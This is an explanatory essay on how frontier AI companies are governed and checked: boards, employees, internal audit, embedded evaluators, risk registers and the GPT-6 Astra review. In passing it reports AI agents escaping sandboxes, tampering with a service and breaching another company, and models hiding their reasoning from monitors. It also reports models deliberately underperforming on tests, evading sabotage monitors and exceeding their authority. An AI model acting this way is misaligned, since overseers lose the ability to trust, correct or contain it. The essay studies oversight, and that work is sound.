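Google, Meta and xAI have no publicly known equivalent of the Trust or the Foundation's committee. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks often leave it unclear who makes the final decision, so shareholder voting power is the best available guide to who could remove that person.

Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and controls a majority of its votes. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and according to the Straits Times article, SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Elon Musk. A director at either company can argue with the founder but would have trouble removing him. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control a majority of votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Neither is its chief executive, but they could replace the chief executive, who makes the decisions.

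Outside shareholders have little influence in such companies. Activist investors at Meta spent years raising concerns about children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with the directors. The non-profit board controlled the whole business at the time and did not need investors' consent. But almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

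People still disagree about why the board dismissed Altman. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of those directors, wrote in 2024 that his long-standing behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and safety procedures. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. It concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

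These accounts are closer than they appear. Directors who think they are getting unreliable information can't tell whether a product is dangerous, even if they have no particular product in mind. The main disagreement is about whether Altman's conduct was bad enough to justify dismissing him, and outsiders lack the evidence to settle that.

The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff work for his successor. Their vague explanation also gave employees little reason to side with them. If nearly everyone had left, the board would have controlled a company that could no longer do much. A veto over one release is easier to use because nobody has to lose their job and the company can keep working. Kolter's committee obtained its delays without a revolt, although outsiders don't know how much they cost the company.

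### Employees as a check

In the 2023 revolt, employees protected a chief executive from his board. Employees can also restrain a chief executive, and they usually see a problem long before any director does.

The mildest step an employee can take is to report a concern internally. Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework, and the company promises to track and investigate these reports. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. An engineer can then check whether the summary matches what she saw in testing. But managers at the same company decide what to do about her report, and legal protection for whistleblowers matters most when those managers do nothing.

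Employees can also refuse to continue, but this is risky for one person acting alone, since a manager can give the work to somebody else. OpenAI has made stopping part of the job in at least one situation, through its 30-minute rule for serious alerts. According to Help Net Security, the rule covers all reinforcement learning and all tests involving tools for models at least as capable as Sol. An on-call engineer needs much less courage to stop a training run when the company has asked her to.

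Resigning attracts more attention, but an employee can do it only once. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. A resignation can alert the public, but it also leaves the company with one fewer sceptic when it makes its next decision.

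On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies could safely release some of their most advanced models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted training to stop. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety, and Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* adds that they thought executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. Some models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to the people monitoring them.

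Axios had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story, but the companies have thousands of employees, so the report doesn't show how common these worries are. It is still important evidence because hardly anyone else has seen the models. Some of the sources also seem not to have expected internal channels to be enough, since they took their concerns to a journalist.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*, and warned that keeping a model internal did not make it safe. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had recently delayed the pre-training of one model to strengthen security. Managers do sometimes slow down, then, but they still decide when to do so. Greg Casar,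 a Democratic congressman, said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly.

### Should boards have a strong veto?

The main argument for a strong veto is that the chief executive, who makes the decision at both OpenAI and Anthropic, also has to raise money and keep up with competitors. Committee members who own no shares and have no launch date to meet can judge the evidence more freely. A veto can also improve decisions even if no one uses it. Staff who know a committee will examine their evidence have to collect it first, and Kolter's testimony suggests this has already happened with some models.

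A board veto could hardly have stopped the July breach, because part-time directors would have had to meet, understand the problem and agree on a response in the short time between the agents' escape and the attack. Directors also get most of their information from the managers they oversee. OpenAI's responders thought they were dealing with a network fault, so a report to the committee would probably have described one.

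A committee can also be too cautious. Its members may expect to be blamed for approving a model that causes harm, but rarely for delaying one that would have helped people. A long delay could keep a useful medical tool from patients or leave customers with an older, less secure product. This is a reason to make the committee explain its vetoes in writing, but not to deny it a veto.

The objections about knowledge and speed apply mostly to emergencies. On-call staff should be able to stop a run immediately, since an unnecessary pause may waste only a few hours. The decision to restart can usually wait for someone more independent. OpenAI's largest training run, for example, was on hold for weeks before it restarted on 28 August, so a committee meeting would have added little delay.

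The same rule might have helped in early July, when OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had tampered with a service. If the restart had required the committee's consent, someone would have had to explain the tampering to people outside the team, who might have asked whether anything similar had happened before.

They might also have accepted a reassuring answer. To check it, the committee would need its own staff who could read the logs, question the responders and report back without going through the chief executive.

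## Who checks that the company's controls work?

In banks and many other firms, internal auditors check managers' claims for the board. They usually work within the three lines model, which separates the people who create a risk, the people who set limits on it, and the people who check the result.

### Builders, risk staff and auditors

For the classifiers that block questions about biological weapons, for example, the first line is the engineers who run the model and its products. They have to connect the classifiers to every product and fix any that break. A risk team, the second line, decides which conversations the classifiers must cover and how many dangerous requests they may miss. It also challenges the engineers, for instance when they want to switch off a classifier because it slows the product down. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether the engineers followed the risk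 team's rules and whether those rules made sense. The auditors don't run any of the systems or set any of the limits, and they report to the board rather than to the managers of either team.

Problems start when one group does two of these jobs. Engineers who set their own limits will be tempted to relax one whenever it delays a launch, and they can do so without anyone's agreement. Risk staff who audit their own rules will probably overlook the same thing twice. If they write a rule about customers' conversations and forget that contractors also use the model, they'll later check only customers' conversations, find the classifiers running and report no problems. Anthropic's classifiers did miss contractors' conversations for eleven months, though not necessarily for this reason.

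AI companies do combine these jobs. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, leads much of the company's safety work. He is also its Responsible Scaling Officer, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions, so he and the chief executive decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. He presumably understands the evidence better than most people could, but he is partly judging his own work, which makes a separate auditor more useful.

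### An internal audit unit for a frontier developer

Internal auditing dates from the 1930s and is now standard at listed companies. But when Stelling and colleagues graded twelve AI developers, seven scored zero for involving internal audit in their safety frameworks. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe what an internal audit unit could look like. They draw on other industries because they found little evidence that anyone checks an AI company's safety controls as a whole. Outside testers have mostly examined specific abilities of individual models.

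Auditors could start by testing the model itself, for example by checking whether its classifiers hold up against a determined attacker. This gives the most direct evidence of danger. But it requires scarce specialists and can delay a release, and its results go out of date quickly because attackers keep finding new jailbreaks.

The systems around the model, such as access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response, change more slowly than the model itself, and ordinary IT auditors already know how to test many of them. But these auditors might confirm that staff would notice a jailbreak without finding out how often jailbreaks succeed.

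Governance costs the least to audit. Auditors read minutes and interview people to find out whether the right person made a decision with the right information. These findings stay valid longer than other audit findings, but they can be badly misleading by themselves. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had written risk registers and incident policies, but it had not patched software flaws it knew about.

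Gomez and colleagues see most value in combining all three, and OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 supports this view. An audit of systems alone might have found that the alerts worked, and one of governance alone might have found a sensible incident procedure. Auditors would have had to trace an alert from the machine to the managers to discover that its significance was lost along the way.

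Auditors can't examine everything, so they rank the company's risks and write a plan, usually for a year, which the board approves. The paper includes a sample list of five risks, among them stolen weights and a cyberattack by an outsider. The list doesn't include an agent breaking into another company on its own, as OpenAI's did seven months later. It is only an illustration, and the paper elsewhere names autonomous behaviour as a core danger, but auditors who planned their year from that list would not have examined this risk. Professional standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance suggests reviewing it every quarter.

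The company also has to choose who does the auditing. Its own employees know how its teams operate and can work within its security systems, but outsiders may not trust their findings. Anyone who recently helped design a safeguard should also wait before auditing it. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company, needs access to sensitive information, and may hope to sell the company consulting services too. Gomez and colleagues prefer that the company employ a chief audit executive who brings in specialists as needed. The mix can change over time. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal auditing in 2018 and did most of it in-house by 2024.

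In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year. Frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so three could come out between audits. More frequent audits would take engineers away from other work, including safety. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest yearly audits for governance and stable systems, more frequent ones after an incident or an unexpected jump in ability, and automatic checks where possible.

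Internal auditors can rapidly review a sudden problem in six to eight weeks. OpenAI had about that long between the first warnings in late May and the breach of Hugging Face in July. Auditors who started at the first warning might still have reported too late, so internal audit can't replace an engineer who has the authority to stop a run. Internal audit is better suited to faults that persist for months because nobody is looking for them.

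The hardest choice is how much access to give auditors. They normally expect to see everything, which at an AI company could include model weights and details of its defences, and each additional person with access is another possible source of leaks. Organisation charts and policies are safe to share but describe only what the company intends, and written procedures describe only how a control should work. To find out whether it does work, auditors need interviews and incident records. To test a model or its monitoring, they need technical material such as logs and test results. Boeing had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, and only audits of actual practice revealed that staff systematically failed to follow them.

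A company can show auditors its most sensitive material in a secure room, for a limited time, and record what they do there. If it still withholds something important, the auditors should say they can offer only "limited assurance", a professional term for a weaker conclusion based on less evidence.

### An audit of a bioweapon filter

Suppose a company tells its board that bioweapon classifiers check every exchange with its most capable model. An auditor asks for the rule, the names of the people who can grant exceptions, and a list of every way to reach the model, including tools that only staff or contractors use. She also asks for logs from both the classifiers and the servers that run the model. The classifiers' log contains only the exchanges they checked, so she needs the servers' log to find any that bypassed them.

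She first compares the totals. Suppose the servers handled 1,012 million exchanges last month and the classifiers checked 1,000 million. The other 12 million went unchecked, which is about the monthly average in the case Anthropic disclosed. If she couldn't get complete totals, she could draw a random sample of 300 exchanges from the servers' log and look for each one in the classifiers' log. With about 1.2% of exchanges unchecked, the sample would have a 97% chance of including at least one of them. If the gap were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be less than 4%, so finding none wouldn't rule out a small gap.

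She traces the missing exchanges to a platform where contractors rate the model's answers. A classifier can also fail while running, so she sends harmless imitations of dangerous requests through every route to the model. The classifiers block them everywhere except on the contractors' platform.

In her report to the board, she describes the fault and explains that the team that built the platform assumed the rule did not apply because it mentioned only "customers". She rates the finding as serious and recommends rewriting the rule, connecting the classifiers to the platform within a week, and searching the unchecked exchanges for dangerous answers. That search is possible only if the company has kept those exchanges. In a sample finding by Gomez and colleagues, a company had deleted the relevant records on its normal schedule before anyone could investigate an incident.

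The manager responsible agrees and sets a date. On that date, the auditor compares the totals again and resends her test requests, because a manager may sincerely but wrongly believe a repair worked. Companies can easily skip this step. Two outside researchers tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026, and the company later told their organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the organisations had not verified the fixes.

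Once the comparison works, the company can run it automatically every day. A daily comparison could have caught Anthropic's gap almost immediately, while a yearly audit might have found it only near the end of the eleven months.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Even a good internal audit does little to reassure the public, because the auditors work for the company and report to its board. So companies have also brought in outside evaluators. In June 2026, for example, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol over a remote connection, with access to its raw reasoning and to a version without guardrails. An embedded evaluator goes further by working inside the company, with access to some of its staff, systems and unreleased models.

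On 12 September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This is a demanding standard, because an employee can follow her colleagues' discussions, ask whoever seems to know the answer, and change her question when she notices something odd. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would put evaluators with such access inside AI companies to assess their safety practices, according to WPXI.

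METR was already examining Anthropic's data when the company made its pledge in September. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said this review was separate from the embedded evaluators in the pledge but was a good illustration of why they would be useful. The review lasted from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon slow it down.

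thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's account of its access. Its researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing use, staff surveys and internal documents on research done by AI. They held about 15 interviews with key staff, on a wide range of subjects that the two sides had settled beforehand and that left out the most sensitive ones. They also met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

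METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found no important bottleneck for the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and was still unsure.

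In polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers, and because one person's productivity gain does not speed up the whole company by as much.

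Access to internal data affected the result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR found 1.9 times using the same kind of test scores, and explained that its figure was higher because it included models the public had not seen.

The report also raised doubts about whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not giving its official view, thought the company had probably already reached "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic told prospective shareholders that month that no current model had done so. The threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress, so the answer could depend on whether the true speedup is 1.5 or 2.5 times.

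Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's full report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers about the redactions and say which findings depended on them.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a good one, since a warning about acceleration would defeat its purpose if it caused more acceleration. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement more than is ideal, as Infobae notes.

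### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for the first phase of its own programme. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said they would also support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. The table compares the terms with those of METR's review of Anthropic. A dash marks a point that OpenAI's announcement does not specify.

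| Assessor | Scope | Duration | Access to staff | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Speed of AI development and its causes | 11 weeks | About 15 interviews and frequent meetings with two researchers | Public report; Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | People whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
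| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | – | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Pre-approved researchers | Findings, after redaction, but nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training, and how to correct it | – | – | Lessons as the work progresses, after redaction; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

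Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Its team of six will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. If OpenAI redacts something, Apollo can explain how the redaction weakens its conclusions.

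Apollo has less freedom to publish what it hears from staff. According to terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

METR will choose its own priorities and experiments within a single training run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR said in October that outside experts should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

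### Do the terms match Altman's promise?

Many AI safety researchers worry that OpenAI's new safety program won't be enough. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance, so an engineer who is worried about her managers is unlikely to raise it with Apollo.

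OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation. All three saw the announcement as a retreat. One, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. They may be resentful, but they know better than most outsiders what an employee can see.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Nathan Calvin, who is often critical of AI companies, thought the agreements were a reasonable first step towards broader ones.

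The company has some reason to be cautious. CNA reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Evaluators are also targets for thieves. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents, though it believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive. These risks are good reasons for supervised devices and secure rooms, but weaker reasons for the company to choose which employees an assessor may talk to, since an approved employee can reveal as many secrets as any other.

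How much the limits matter depends on what the assessor wants to learn. Apollo mainly needs models, training data and computing power to find out whether training rewarded deception, and OpenAI has agreed to supply a selection of these. An assessor checking whether a company takes its own alarms seriously needs to read staff messages and speak to people whom managers might not have picked. Failure to act on alarms was the weakness before the Hugging Face breach, when several teams each saw part of the problem and carried on. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, but none of the four agreements covers them. thezvi points out that none of the assessors checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

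OpenAI would have drawn less criticism if it had described the programme as four useful research projects. The programme falls well short of Altman's own standard of employee-like access.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to keep the client happy. METR avoids this by taking no payment for risk assessments, and has raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources. However, METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company could make much of its work impossible by withdrawing access.

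METR still publishes unwelcome conclusions. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic then gave METR more access than before, so criticism evidently doesn't always end the relationship.

Goodfire's position is less clear. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down, perhaps to stay independent. Even so, an organisation that helps OpenAI debug its models would not be a good judge of whether the debugging worked.

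Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the same concern about any firm that audits controls it helped to design. She adds that the White House Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells accredited audits and would probably gain from stricter definitions, but the gap exists either way. One company could buy a thorough inspection and another a favourable report on a few easy questions, and both could claim an independent assessment.

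According to Mother Jones, OpenAI chose its own four assessors and in many cases can approve individual members of their teams. A background check is reasonable, but a company that can reject people without giving a reason can also keep out its most effective critics. OpenAI could let its board's safety committee choose instead. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by giving its Trust a say in choosing outside reviewers.

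Evaluators' right to publish has varied widely between reviews. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its public post about its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol. Communications staff have an interest in how a finding sounds. In the July and August test of OpenAI's monitoring, the company received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

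Other reviews gave readers much more information. In March METR (2026) commented on each of five redactions in an Anthropic report, and judged that publishing the missing text would have done the company some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from the removals it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Apollo's terms come close to this standard, so they are better on publication than on access to staff.

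### What a clean audit leaves open

A process audit can establish that a company did what it said it would do, but not that this was enough. For example, an auditor reviewing the launch of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update could have correctly reported that staff followed the launch procedure, because the procedure did not require a test for sycophancy.

A more ambitious auditor would also have asked whether the list of tests was complete. By talking to OpenAI's researchers, she could have learned that their work on emotional reliance was not part of the launch process, a gap that the launch records alone would not have revealed.

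Tests of the model have the opposite weakness. Apollo may find that a model shows no sign of working against its developers, but it can't promise that OpenAI will repeat the tests on the next version or stop if the result changes. Desai warns that readers can also mistake a narrow result for a general one. If METR finds nothing alarming in OpenAI's largest training run, it will have learned little about the company's other runs.

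## How can long-term foresight and product review be combined?

A company can combine foresight and product review by using its forecasts of dangerous abilities to decide which tests a product has to pass before launch, and by revising those forecasts as staff learn from products and internal use. Launch teams can ignore forecasts that don't affect launches, and a company that never revises its forecasts keeps preparing for the dangers it originally expected.

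Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI companies can learn safety from accidents, as older industries mostly did, because the worst harms may be irreversible. But most AI product failures are small and frequent, and a company that fixes them without studying them wastes some of its best evidence about how models behave outside tests.

### One register for both kinds of risk

The company first needs a single risk register, a list of what could go seriously wrong, with a named person responsible for each entry. Campos and colleagues call this person the risk owner. Two entries might look like this (both are illustrative):

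| | Cyberattack by an AI agent | Emotional dependence on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of security research | Head of safety for the chatbot |
| Forecast | A model could attack well-defended systems within nine months | Dependence will grow once the chatbot remembers more about its users |
| Alert level | The model completes half of a set of 14-hour hacking tasks | The share of users with signs of dependence rises by a quarter |
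| Gate for products | No internet access for agents until staff have tested the monitoring | No longer memory until a trial lasting several weeks finds no rise |
| Findings that would change the forecast | Customers' agents get around their permissions | Complaints, doctors' reports and very frequent use |

OpenAI's framework leaves out most harms that build up slowly, but a register like this one can easily include them. The owner of the second entry can forecast how longer memory will affect lonely users, just as her colleague forecasts hacking ability, and she probably has better data.

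The owner also receives reports that would otherwise be scattered. If one person at OpenAI had been responsible for the risk of agents leaving their sandboxes, she would have heard about the message board in May, the alert in June and the tampering in July before the breach of Hugging Face. She would still have needed time to read the reports and authority to act on them. A company could let owners hold up a launch until the chief executive overrules them in writing.

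### Alerts, escalation and revision

Each threshold needs an alert level some way below it, so that staff can start work on safeguards before they need them. In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) already had a version of this, called "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn staff that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alerts. The company also says it tries to learn from incidents and from monitoring after launch, so evidence from products can inform forecasts.

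Google DeepMind keeps a lot of discretion, however. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff may change the threshold if they judge that the model is still far from the critical level. This makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, but someone outside the product team should have to approve the change. For misuse risks such as cyberattacks, Google DeepMind also requires proof of adequate product safeguards before external release but not before internal use.

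Escalation rules specify who hears about a finding, how quickly, and what stops in the meantime. OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers emergencies, but the combined design also needs a slower rule for findings that look minor to a product team. Suppose a few customers report that a coding agent opened folders they had told it to leave alone, and the product team could fix this with a new instruction and close the complaint. Under the slower rule, the team would also have to tell the owner of the cyberattack entry within a day or so, and she could check whether agents in training were doing the same thing. But if the rule is too broad, she could get hundreds of trivial reports and miss the important one.

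The company should revise the register after every serious incident and also on fixed dates, since a year with no known incidents may only mean that nobody noticed any. The framework versions listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page up to April 2026 came out about seven to nine months apart. If an ability doubles every four months, it more than triples in seven, so the individual forecasts need updating more often than the framework.

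### How early should the alert come?

The right alert level depends on how fast models improve and how long the safeguards take to build. The illustrative example below measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need.

Suppose experts decide that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, and engineers need T months to prepare safeguards. If the horizon doubles every D months, it will double T/D times while they work. The alert therefore belongs at 2^(−T/D) of the danger level. With T = 6:

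- If D = 4, the horizon doubles one and a half times, so the alert belongs at 40 × 2^(−1.5), or about 14 hours.
- If D = 7, it doubles about 0.86 times, and the alert belongs at about 22 hours.

A company that is unsure of the rate should plan for the faster one. If it expects a doubling every seven months and sets the alert at 22 hours, but the doublings come every four months, it will have less than three and a half months to do six months of work. If it plans for four months and the doublings take seven, it will be ready four and a half months early.

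The formula assumes that ability grows at a steady rate, that the engineers have estimated their own work correctly, and that staff notice as soon as a model passes the alert. The last assumption is the most obviously wrong, because ability jumps with each new model. If one model falls just short of the alert and the company doesn't test again until its next major release, about 110 days later, 3.6 of the six months will have passed. To keep the full six months, the company has to add the gap between models to T, which lowers the alerts to about 7.5 and 15 hours.

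Measurement is also a problem. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 14-hour alert is just below that limit, but the 22-hour alert and the danger level are above it. Staff could therefore see a model pass 14 hours but be unable to tell whether it had reached 20 hours or 45. The company would have to develop longer tests in advance or treat any model beyond 16 hours as dangerous.

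### Why a limit for each product is not enough

A company can approve every product correctly under its own rules and still take more risk than it meant to. As another illustration, suppose it makes 40 launches in a year, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of causing serious harm. Each launch looks safe, but the chance that at least one causes serious harm is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%. To keep the total risk for the year to 2%, the company would have to limit the risk of each launch to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

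In practice the launches would not be independent. If all 40 products relied on the same filter, the chance of any harm would be lower than 18%, but one fault in the filter could affect every product at once. The register should therefore record which products share a safeguard.

Campos and colleagues recommend setting a tolerance for total risk over a period of time. One of their examples is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A company could count the risk from each launch toward such a limit. Riskier launches would use up more of it, and once little was left, the next product would have to wait or get better safeguards.

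Estimates of the risk from each approval would be rough, because no current test can distinguish a 0.05% chance of disaster from a 0.5% chance. But managers who add them up would at least notice that their fortieth approval of the year adds to the risk from the previous 39.

### The GPT-6 Astra case

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 is probably the clearest public example of a forecast affecting a particular product. OpenAI had defined the threshold for Critical cybersecurity capability well in advance, in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal.

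In early August, Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical ability. The company reached this conclusion on the night of 6 August and published it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent, including in training and tests. On 18 August, OpenAI said that many of the paused jobs were still on hold and that it was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first.

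OpenAI attributes its two-week pause in frontier training that summer to the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra. The threshold therefore explains only the measures taken from 7 August.

Staff then collected more evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, Astra built an attack that let it run commands on the underlying computer when a well-protected browser opened a single file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

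On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first model to get that rating, and began releasing it two days later. The standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, including writing programs to prove that a flaw can be exploited, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI first gave those functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also added monitors that stop actions the user may not have authorised. Axios notes that these can interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

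OpenAI also applied lessons from incidents and internal use to the review. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach and gave models a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI based its monitors for customers on those it had used internally. The company also began rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

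The case shows that a threshold written in advance can lead a company to change course within a day, even when the evidence is uncertain and acting on it has drawbacks. Staff didn't have to argue during the launch about what would count as dangerous.

But the warning came late. OpenAI had released its first model rated High in cybersecurity in February and had no alert level between High and Critical. With an intermediate level, it might have finished the secure systems before Astra needed them. Keeping the 2023 framework's Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI removed in 2025, would not have helped here, because both were below High. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argued that those levels had helped people compare how dangerous different models were.

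There is also no proof that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to launch in 27 days, and it judged its own work by whether the risk was "sufficiently" minimised, a standard with no numerical threshold. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model alone let through about one attempt in 12. Filters and account checks should stop many of these, but determined attackers can try again.

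Astra's monitors have a weakness too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that the conditions were artificial and that Astra broke fewer safety rules overall. But six days after the launch, it added that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. Later that month, OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model had exceeded its authority.

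Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the restrictions prevented an attack. If criminals never use Astra for a major attack, the restrictions may have worked, or criminals may have used something else.

### One chain of review or two councils?

OpenAI handled Astra through one review chain, in which the Safety Advisory Group oversees the whole framework and also advises on individual models.

Google DeepMind divides the work between two councils, according to its *Responsibility & Safety* page as of March 2026. The Responsibility and Safety Council, led by the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the head of responsibility, Helen King, reviews research, projects and collaborations. The AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The councils work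 closely together and overlap somewhat, since the first also monitors emerging risks (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves new models, while other reviewers examine the many applications built on them. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, gives advice on the long term. Google's councils on AGI can only make recommendations, so the decision to release a model rests with the Launch Review forum.

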